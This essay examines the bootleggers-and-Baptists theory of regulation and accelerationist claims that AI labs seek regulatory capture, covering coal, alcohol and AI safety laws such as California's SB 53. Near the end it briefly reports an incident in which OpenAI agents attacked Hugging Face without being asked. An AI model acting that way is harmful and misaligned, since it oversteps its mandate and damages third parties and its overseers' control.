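In the covert kind, one group can play both parts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lasting rule needs two distinct groups. Yandle had already described such a case in 1999. Members of Congress from oil-producing areas were attacking a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association responded by celebrating Earth Day 1998 and promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the EPA took up the argument, and the subsidy survived.

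### Scrubbers and high-sulphur coal

Yandle's best example is a clean-air rule from 1977. Burning coal turns its sulphur into sulphur dioxide, a pollutant. A power station can emit less of it by buying coal with less sulphur, which in the United States came from the West, or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. Mines in the East and Midwest produced mostly high-sulphur coal, so they stood to lose customers if power companies could choose either method.

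Congress took away most of that choice when it amended the Clean Air Act to require a scrubber on every new coal-fired power plant, however clean its coal.

Suppose a new power station in Ohio can buy eastern coal for $30 a ton, or western coal that gives the same heat for $40, and that running a scrubber adds $15 a ton. If the law only limits emissions, and western coal meets the limit without a scrubber, the station will buy western coal for $40 because eastern coal with scrubbing costs $45. If the law requires a scrubber for either coal, western coal costs $55 and eastern coal still costs $45. The station then buys eastern coal, and its customers pay an extra $5 a ton.

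President Carter signed the amendments on 7 August 1977 and praised them as a programme for "achieving and preserving healthy air" (quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977*, 1977). They also included a requirement to use locally available coal, a provision that the legislative analysis *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* examines alongside the standards for new plants. Using local coal has no obvious health benefit. Ackerman and Hassler (1981) called the result a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers" in the subtitle of *Clean coal/dirty air*.

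Yandle reports that eastern coal interests and most environmental groups celebrated the law. Western miners and electricity customers had no reason to celebrate, nor, in some cases, did people who wanted clean air. The rule made new power stations more expensive but exempted existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep old stations running. *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, later objected that ageing plants were still burning "cheap, dirty coal".

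As Yandle's model predicts, the rule required a particular technology and set stricter terms for newcomers. But the allies disagreed about how strict the rule should be. According to *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*, the coal industry and the power companies spent the following years fighting environmentalists over how much sulphur dioxide new stations had to remove. Both sides also had money at stake, since western mines stood to lose what eastern mines gained. The model explains why the eastern mines welcomed environmentalists' support, but not why they beat the western mines, which could also have claimed to offer cleaner air.

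### Tests on alcohol laws

In *Labor markets and sunday closing laws*, Price and Yandle (1987) tried to explain statistically which states had Sunday closing laws in 1970 and 1984. They found that union membership made a law more likely and women's employment made one less likely. By 1984, the effect of union membership had weakened and that of women's employment had grown. Perhaps unions wanted a day off for shop workers, and households in which both adults worked wanted to shop on Sundays. These findings concern economic demand for the laws and don't show whether a law also needs moral supporters.

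Moorhouse (1984) found that Sunday closing laws reduced the number of food stores in a market, but thought the real impetus for the laws might have come from religious conviction rather than from shopkeepers seeking higher profits. If he was right, the laws that gave the model its name may not have needed commercial support.

Beer offers better evidence that the two groups matter together. Gohmann (2016), in *Why Are There so Few Breweries in the South?*, found that southern states with larger campaign contributions from big brewers, more beer distributors, or more Southern Baptists had fewer breweries. In other regions, these relationships were insignificant or reversed. Gohmann and Smith think other regions have too few Baptists to elect legislators who would keep restrictive laws, which would mean that brewers' contributions work only where enough voters support the laws on moral grounds.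 But the South differs from other regions in many other ways, and the pattern seems to be fading. The number of American craft breweries rose from 4,847 in 2015 to 8,386 in 2019, with much of the growth in the South.

The most direct test comes from Arkansas, where each county can vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. Liquor stores in a "wet" county lose customers when a "dry" neighbour legalises sales, so they are bootleggers in Yandle's sense even though their business is legal. In the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl uses mandatory disclosure reports to find out who paid for the campaigns.

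Supporters of legalisation must collect signatures from 38% of a county's registered voters to get a vote. Turnout rarely exceeds 50%, so a measure that reaches the ballot will almost certainly pass. Opponents therefore have a better chance if they challenge the signatures in court, which is expensive.

In Sharp County in 2008, a committee funded mostly by churches raised about $18,000 to oppose legalisation. Another committee, funded by liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the state line, raised $56,000. Together they spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees and kept the measure off the ballot. They had sued separately, and the church group was unhappy when the courts merged the cases. One of its members insisted that taking alcohol money had always been "out of the question". In 2012 the liquor stores stayed out, and the churches lost after raising about $11,000 and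 spending most of it on advertising and none on lawyers.

Other counties followed a similar pattern. Eleven had legalised sales since 2006, and only one of them, Saline, had faced a large campaign by liquor stores. The stores there raised $157,500, and the other side, funded mainly by Walmart, raised over $700,000. Most of the petitions that failed in 2014 and 2016 had met well-funded opposition from liquor stores.

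This is good evidence that churches needed a commercial ally, although the stores may have spent money mainly where they expected to win. It is weaker evidence that the stores needed the churches, because Horpedahl compares counties with and without liquor-store money, which shows little about how the stores would have done with no religious support. In some counties where petitions failed, religious groups formed no committee. Their main contribution was to give reporters someone more sympathetic than a liquor-store owner to interview.

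### Mixed motives and missing partners

The two labels are harder to apply to a company that sincerely shares the campaigners' aim. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers are "simply in it for the money", which excludes such a company. If a bootlegger is a party that supports a rule *because* it profits, a company that would support the rule even at a loss is a Baptist, even if it profits. Many companies probably have both motives. Their choice between versions of a rule may show which motive is stronger, since a company that cares mainly about safety should accept a version that protects the public equally well but gives it no advantage over competitors.

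Profit alone is therefore poor evidence that a company supported a regulation. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up the price of timber. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules, but its profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million. It would have gained from the higher price whether or not it supported the restrictions. More suspiciously, Yandle reports that the company employed biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland.

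Paid advocates raise a similar problem. Art Carden, reviewing the 2014 book for the Independent Institute, distinguishes groups that form on their own from groups that companies fund and fake groups that companies create. A fake group is a covert bootlegger. A donation to a real group may only amplify what it already believed, so it helps to know what position the group held before the donation. Zywicki (2002), in *Baptists?*, goes further and asks whether environmental groups might themselves be self-interested. But a paid advocate is as useful as an unpaid one for passing a law, as long as the public trusts them.

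Some rules seem to have moral support but no bootleggers. Smith and Yandle compare a moral appeal without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, disagrees, citing laws against "price gouging", or sharply raising prices after a disaster. Such laws would hold down local merchants' own prices, even though the merchants might like to keep out sellers who rush in to charge high prices. Lee thinks politicians pass these laws because voters are angry, and that no bootlegger or organised Baptist group needs to push for them.

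Some cases involve financial interests but no obvious moral campaigner. Smith and Yandle describe the American bank bailout of 2008 as a bootlegger without a Baptist. Carden doubts this, because when he criticised bailouts to a group of retired people, several objected that they had neither the time nor the savings to wait out a recession.

### What would count against the model

Public choice theorists can find a self-interested story behind almost any rule, and Carden's doubt suggests that Yandle's extra requirement, a moral supporter, is nearly as easy to meet. Yandle wrote that once people understand the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". His former colleague Richard McKenzie, who discussed the idea with him early on, recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's book that listeners kept asking what was wrong with it because it seemed "too neat and settled". McKenzie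 also complains that the minimum-wage debate has too many bootleggers and Baptists on both sides. If both sides have a coalition, identifying one does not explain which side wins.

Defenders can also adjust the model to fit awkward cases. If there is no separate Baptist, they can say the bootlegger is acting covertly. Horpedahl calls it a puzzle that the liquor stores stayed out of the 2012 fight in Sharp County, but concludes that they "must" have stopped seeing the fight as in their interest. The same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion if they had joined in.

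Yandle's strong claim would be weakened if a group of costly social rules had lasted for decades without support from any business that gained from them. Price-gouging laws may be an example. The claim would also be weakened if rules with only commercial backing lasted as long as rules with both commercial and moral backing. His prediction about the form rules take would be weakened if established companies regularly lobbied for pollution taxes, or for standards that gave them no advantage over newcomers.

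Defenders can reasonably answer the charge that the model can't be proved wrong. Researchers can identify the groups from records made before anyone knows the outcome, as the Arkansas filings allow, and then check whether the coalition wins. They can also study a complete set of laws rather than picking cases that fit. DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, examined all 13 American laws then in force that used import restrictions to press other countries into conservation measures. She concluded that the laws arose from an interaction between industry and environmentalists, not simply from industry's efforts to escape foreign competition. But because the study covered only laws that passed, and not bills that failed, it is hard to know how much the coalition helped.

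A weaker version of the theory, that such coalitions are common and often help a rule pass, survives most of these objections. Lee accepts something like it even though he rejects the sailboat claim. But a common pattern is not enough to show what happened in a particular case. Someone who applies the model to AI, as the investor Marc Andreessen has, still needs to say which provision a company wants, how the company would profit from it, and whether the company would still support the law without it.

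## The argument as accelerationists apply it to AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems. Other technology executives also called for regulation. Companies usually resist new rules, and the investor Marc Andreessen soon offered an explanation for these requests.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, sorted the people calling for restrictions into two groups. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens society. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not challenge. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying on a podcast a month later that such regulation would require an AI business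 to have "fleets of lawyers", former officials on its staff and long compliance checklists. Andreessen's firm declined to tell Confino which big companies he meant.

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the law and are now much larger. This is weak evidence because the banks could have grown for other reasons, and the essay does not identify a provision that helped them.

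Andreessen also suspects some of the Baptists, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This stretches Yandle's term, which describes people who profit from the rule. A safety researcher draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes anything, although alarm may help bring in the next grant. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed its link for paid critics at universities and found that it led to Stanford researchers who had identified many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

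Jacobs also complains that Andreessen never examines his own motives. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and his essay ends by promising that the firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. In 2023 he also sat on the board of Meta, which publishes open-weight models. Rules that made such models harder to release could have cost him money in both roles.

### Why Prohibition is a different example

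Andreessen's bootleggers profited from national Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920, rather than from the Sunday closing laws in Yandle's example. Moralists and criminals benefit from the same restriction in both cases, so the basic idea still holds. But Prohibition makes Andreessen's conclusion look more natural than Sunday closing laws would.

Yandle's model doesn't imply that the moral campaigners are always dupes. Prohibition gives that impression because it is famous as a reform that failed and made gangsters rich, but with a Sunday closing law, both the Baptists and the bootleggers get much of what they want. Similarly, a safety advocate who wanted outside testing of AI models, and got it, would not have lost merely because Anthropic gained too.

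Prohibition is also poor evidence about who gets a rule passed. The ban created most of the bootleggers' business, so their later profits do not show that they campaigned for it. The Arkansas liquor stores are a better precedent, because they were in business before the ballot fights and disclosure records show what they spent on them. Prohibition also lasted only until 1933, so it is an awkward example for a theory about rules that last.

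Neither alcohol law closely resembles what the labs are asking for. A bootlegger ignores the law that helps him, but a frontier lab would have to obey the rules it supports, so it would gain only if compliance hurt its competitors more. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for gaining market share or pricing power by making competitors' operations more expensive.

### Sacks against Anthropic

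On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (quoted in Pietsch).

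The main law behind the quarrel seems to have been SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard, but had backed the state law only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules could spare start-ups by applying only above a threshold. He also thought openness now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited nuclear power as an industry that had suffered one.

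Clark's point about thresholds directly answers the charge of harming start-ups, if the thresholds work. His preference for a federal standard helps Anthropic's defence less, because national companies often want one uniform rule for commercial reasons, as Yandle observed of pollution law.

A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also declared support for AI start-ups. Statements like these are easy for a company to make and reveal little about its motives.

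Observers took Sacks to be questioning Anthropic's sincerity, as well as saying that it stood to gain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarized his core claim as saying that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". Albergotti called this a convenient line for accelerationists in the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors, and judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cites Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI and accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried. Shapira still calls the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can handle while it builds the technology.

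Sacks's words also allow a weaker reading, in which the people spreading fear could feel it themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he described pessimism about AI as a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States, which sounds more like a complaint about a mistaken belief than about a trick. But calling a strategy "sophisticated" implies a plan, and Sacks has never said that Anthropic's leaders merely happen to benefit from an honest error.

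### Driving licences and restaurants

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, and thought this was making business harder for the whole industry.

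Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings are bad for business is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, which assumes the warnings are meant to make Anthropic money. Both could be true if the damage is spread across the industry and the benefit goes mainly to Anthropic, but a critic who believes this should explain why Anthropic expects to gain more than it loses.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Sacks answered that any new regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with queues of models waiting for approval while China moved ahead without such constraints. He added that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". This last objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because if concentrated control of AI is dangerous, a rule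 that leaves only a few developers is a safety problem.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, responds that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn thinks this is less true since California passed its law. He concedes that large restaurant chains probably find compliance easier than small ones do, but argues that the public is still better off with food safety rules. He also points out that China already has some AI rules that are stricter than America's, such as those on labelling AI-generated content.

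The restaurant example is a good answer to the claim that safety regulation must end competition. It is a weaker answer to Sacks's worry about queues, because restaurants don't need an inspector to approve each new dish. Medicines would be a closer comparison, since regulators approve them one at a time. The number of firms also matters, because a city can lose a tenth of its restaurants with little effect, while only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI.

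### The cartel charge of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that the labs improve their models more slowly. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have, and governments would require other frontier companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

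Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks first replied that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. Any one of them could slow down alone, but it would fall behind the others. Amodei argues that coordination would let the labs take more time without giving up their commercial position. A few days later, Sacks accused the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and said that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

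The columnist Erick Erickson quotes that reply in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) and expands on it. Like Sacks, he objects to fixed costs, specifically those of the third-party audits Amodei asks for. He adds that Amodei's essay does not ask for product liability, which would grow with the harm a product does and so would fall on Anthropic too. Erickson also claims that people who invested in Anthropic fund many of the groups demanding regulation. He thinks an approval process based on model size would protect the closed labs from open models such as Meta's, which he estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones.

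The comparison between audits and liability is the most useful part of this argument because it concerns which version of a rule a company prefers. But a company could also favour audits because liability compensates for harm after it happens, and Amodei says he fears harm too large for anyone to pay for.

The charge of forming a cartel also fits badly with the charge of keeping out newcomers. If open-weight competitors are only four months behind the leading labs, an agreement among those labs to slow down would help the competitors catch up. To protect the labs, the agreement would have to bind the competitors too. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic did stay out of an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, but OpenAI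 and Google signed it. On that question, at least, the big companies did not have the common position that Andreessen had attributed to them.

### A version that assumes good faith

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar conclusion with less hostility. It accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that even people in the industry may share their concerns. It expects capture anyway, because regulation from such a coalition tends to cost smaller firms relatively more.

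R Street's analysis is mostly about incentives. The market for AI models is fiercely competitive. R Street cites research that found that five or six companies have traded the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen roughly 80% since 2023. Incumbents under that much pressure have a reason to ask the state for protection. They may also help to write a mild rule now to avoid a harsher one later. They know more about their systems than legislators do, so they can influence technical definitions, including which developers a law covers. They have also already done the work of organising politically, while companies that might one day compete with them have no lobby because they do not exist yet.

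R Street gives advocates a more active role than most versions of the theory do. Few lawmakers know much about a new technology, so advocates who meet them repeatedly can influence which problems they see as important and which solutions they think of. Company lobbyists then work on the details of a bill whose general purpose the advocates have already made respectable.

The argument explains well why a lab might want regulatory capture and why it might succeed, but it is weaker evidence that any lab has tried. R Street concludes only that seeking capture "may be a rational strategy". Under Stigler's theory, the same market evidence also gives reason to doubt that leading firms in a fast-changing industry want barriers to entry at all.

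Yandle had already applied his model to Altman's testimony in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He thought Altman was playing both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Altman's warning about extinction supplied the moral appeal, and the licensing agency he proposed could let OpenAI help set the standards for everyone else. Yandle wrote that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

He worried mainly about the form regulation was taking. In the past, an agency studied a problem for years and then issued a rule. With AI, he saw companies, officials and campaigners meeting continually, sometimes in "sandboxes" where firms try out products alongside regulators. Competitors who learn each other's plans this way may stop surprising each other. He thought traditional rules had their own problems but at least left companies free to compete within fixed limits. On this view, the danger is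 cooperation between companies and officials, and a strict rule that kept them apart might be safer than a flexible one.

### Five premises

Andreessen's essay contains every step of the argument, though it does not number them. The other speakers rely on only some of the steps.

1. Sincere advocates make AI safety rules politically possible.
2. Such rules would burden the leading labs' competitors more than the labs.
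3. The labs seek the rules for that reason.
4. The resulting rules will serve the labs and not the public.
5. Therefore, legislators should reject the rules.

| Speaker | 1. Sincere advocates | 2. Burden on competitors | 3. Labs' motive | 4. Labs gain, public does not | 5. Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Yes, but some are paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sacks | Does not rely on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
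| Erickson | Doubts their independence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposes size-based approval |
| R Street Institute | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Likely | Prefers private governance |
| Yandle | Leaves sincerity open | Probably | Leaves it open | Fears so | Not every kind of rule |

Sacks's "mostly" reflects his remark that some ideas in the October draft bill could be reasonable if they were limited to true frontier companies.

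The mild version of the argument needs only the first two premises and a cautious form of the fourth. Its claim is that commercial interests will distort safety rules, whatever anyone intends, and that legislators should look for the distortion. R Street and Yandle take roughly this position. The strong version adds that the labs' concern for safety is a pretext, so it depends on the third premise. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* comes close to the strong version by claiming that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Andreessen combines the two versions by distinguishing honest campaigners from cynical executives.

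The fourth premise does not follow from the first three. Labs could seek a rule for selfish reasons and the public could still benefit, as it did when Alaska's crab fishery adopted quotas that favoured the larger boats. Supporting the fourth premise requires evidence about the effects of particular rules.

The fifth does not follow from the fourth either, because legislators could write different rules. Several critics who distrust the labs draw that conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. But he agrees that an unregulated race produces bad incentives, and he wants regulation from outside the industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but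 also set out how to structure safety talks among the labs. Noah also wants regulation that the labs do not design.

R Street argues more directly for the fifth premise, claiming that safety legislation invites capture "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks. That may be true, but whether to regulate still depends on the size of the risk. A somewhat captured rule might be worth having if there is a serious chance of catastrophe, but not if the danger is trivial. R Street's case against regulation therefore also requires that its preferred alternative, private governance through insurers and voluntary standards, can handle the remaining risks.

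### What a motive can show

Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it no more has goals of its own than a toaster does. He also objects that believers in catastrophe propose no test that could prove them wrong. He then returns to motives, and suggests that people who build AI and warn about it are claiming credit for the importance of their work, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a cult.

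The concession is correct. An engineer who says a bridge is about to collapse may be right even if she owns a company that repairs bridges. A motive can explain why someone makes a claim, but people with something to gain often tell the truth, and some of them went into the business because they believed the problem was real.

When listeners cannot check a claim, the speaker's motive affects how much weight it deserves. Suppose 20 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain warns about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so the chance that a warning from this expert is correct is 18 in 26, or about 69%. Suppose another expert profits from alarm and warns about the same 18 dangerous technologies but also 48 of the safe ones. The chance that this expert's warning is correct is only 18 in 66, or about 27%. If the expert would warn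 about everything, a warning would leave the chance of danger at 20%.

In this example, the labs' profit motive is a reason for the listener to lower their estimate of AI risk toward what they already had reason to believe, but not below it. A critic would need separate evidence to conclude that AI is safe.

An investor in AI start-ups has a reason to call the technology safe whether or not it is, so Andreessen's and Sacks's assurances deserve less weight than those of someone without a stake. It would be inconsistent to give Amodei's warnings less weight because he owns shares in Anthropic but accept Andreessen's assurances at face value.

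The discount also does not apply to evidence that others can examine. Amodei's September essay cites an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards. Readers can consider this incident without trusting Amodei. It also weakens Andreessen's claim that nobody could test such fears, because investigators can observe whether AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not give them. It does not settle whether such systems could threaten humanity.

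Listeners can also consult people without the motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 10% or higher. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and that Amodei was discussing it in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Andreessen could reply that academics also like to think their field is momentous, but that explanation doesn't involve regulatory capture and gives no reason to think Amodei invented his fear to sell a licensing scheme.

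Early, sincere belief in the danger is therefore a strong reply to the strong version of the argument, but it does little to answer the mild version. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still prefer the rule that costs their company least among several that would reduce the danger. Their motive matters more when they recommend a particular threshold or auditor than when they say a danger exists.

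## Whether AI safety rules would hurt competitors

Accelerationists argue that AI safety rules would burden the leading labs' competitors more than the labs themselves. A company can gain from a change that costs it money if the change costs its competitors more, as a legal dispute over American mining in the 1960s shows. An industry-wide contract raised miners' wages. Small firms relied more on labour than large firms, which used more machinery, so the wage rise increased the small firms' costs more.

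*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) treats this case as one example of a general strategy. Antitrust lawyers had worried more about predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The company may never recover those losses. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, it can profit at once, even if the rivals stay in business. Regulation is one way to do this. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

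### When a costly rule pays

Their model has a dominant firm and many small rivals. If a rule makes each unit more expensive for the rivals to supply, they supply less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔP > ΔAC

The size of the price rise depends on the market:

ΔP ≈ ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in a rival's cost of supplying one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers purchase ε% less and rivals produce η% more.

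Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 5. The bracket is 1.5, so a rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by about $2. If the rule adds $1.50 to the dominant firm's own cost per unit, the firm gains 50 cents on every unit. If buyers were more sensitive to price, with ε at 4, the bracket would be 3 and the price would rise by $1. The firm would lose 50 cents a unit, though it might make up the loss by changing how much it sold.

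A rule can hurt rivals without hurting customers. Salop and Scheffman note that buyers may be better off even at a higher price if the change that raises the price also makes the product worth more to them. Outside testing might do this for a hospital choosing an AI model. Scheffman and Higgins write in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that the theory gives little help in telling harmful strategies from ordinary competition, which also takes business away from rivals.

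### A $10 million rule, with and without an exemption

The model fits AI safety rules imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. But much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. A company spends about the same writing a risk assessment whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the expense gives it no reason to charge more for the next sale. A fixed cost therefore helps the dominant firm mainly by making some rivals quit or keeping others from starting.

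Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, and then suppose legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company bears 200 times the burden of the largest, relative to its revenue. But the largest still has to gain enough business to cover its own $10 million cost. If the rule drives out ten start-ups with revenue of $50 million each, $500 million in sales becomes available. At a profit margin of 20%, the large company breaks even if it wins a tenth of those sales. It loses money if it wins less than that because customers go to other large labs or download a free model.

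With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing and the large lab pays $10 million, so the rule now slightly favours the start-up. Companies just above the exemption threshold have the most reason to complain, because they pay about 17 times as large a share of their revenue as the biggest lab does.

The threshold can also discourage growth. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below such thresholds. In this example, a company that earns 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales gains from crossing $500 million only if it expects to pass $600 million. That could matter to a slow-growing firm, but a start-up that doubles its sales every year would get through the range in about three months.

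### Privacy, workplace and pollution rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, applies to small companies as well as large ones. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share.

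By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, though concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found a larger effect among mobile apps. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law led about a third of them to leave and cut new arrivals by half.

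Exempting small companies from a rule may not protect them. In the website study, small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them. A website can get into legal trouble for using a careless supplier, so a well-known supplier may look safer. Business customers could choose AI suppliers the same way. If a hospital comes to expect a published safety framework, a start-up may have to write one even though the law exempts it.

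In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Bartel and Thomas studied how American workplace-safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits. They separated the direct cost of complying from the indirect gain a company makes when a rule costs its competitors more. Competitors may pay more because compliance is harder for them or because inspectors treat them more strictly. They found that the indirect gain could outweigh the direct cost, and that large firms and unionised workforces tended to benefit at the expense of smaller, non-union competitors.

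In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues from the history of laws about new technologies since the printing press that such laws tend to entrench incumbents, and that courts applying general law on fraud and injury would usually do better. The GDPR and the older American rules support his worry about incumbents. But they give less guidance about the main AI safety laws in the United States, which exempt small firms from most of their requirements.

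### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The best example of a rule closer to licensing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Most of these measures identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

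| Rule | Training threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations for the full duties | None | Test models; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
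| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Take part in federal testing before release |

California's law comes closest to the exemption in the worked example. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that exceeds the training threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a small lab controlled by a large company still has the full duties.

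The statute includes no estimate of compliance costs, but its revenue test limits how large they can be relative to a company's revenue. If the full duties required ten staff at $300,000 each, the $3 million total would be at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company subject to them. Companies also have considerable freedom in how they comply. Ziosi explains that California trusts frontier companies to design their own methods of managing risk and assigns government bodies to verify their claims.

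Legislators reduced SB 53's effect on small developers as they revised it. *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. When the law was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the training threshold.

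These limits could change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it in August 2026. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general use regulations to change who the law covered, but the final law leaves that decision to the legislature.

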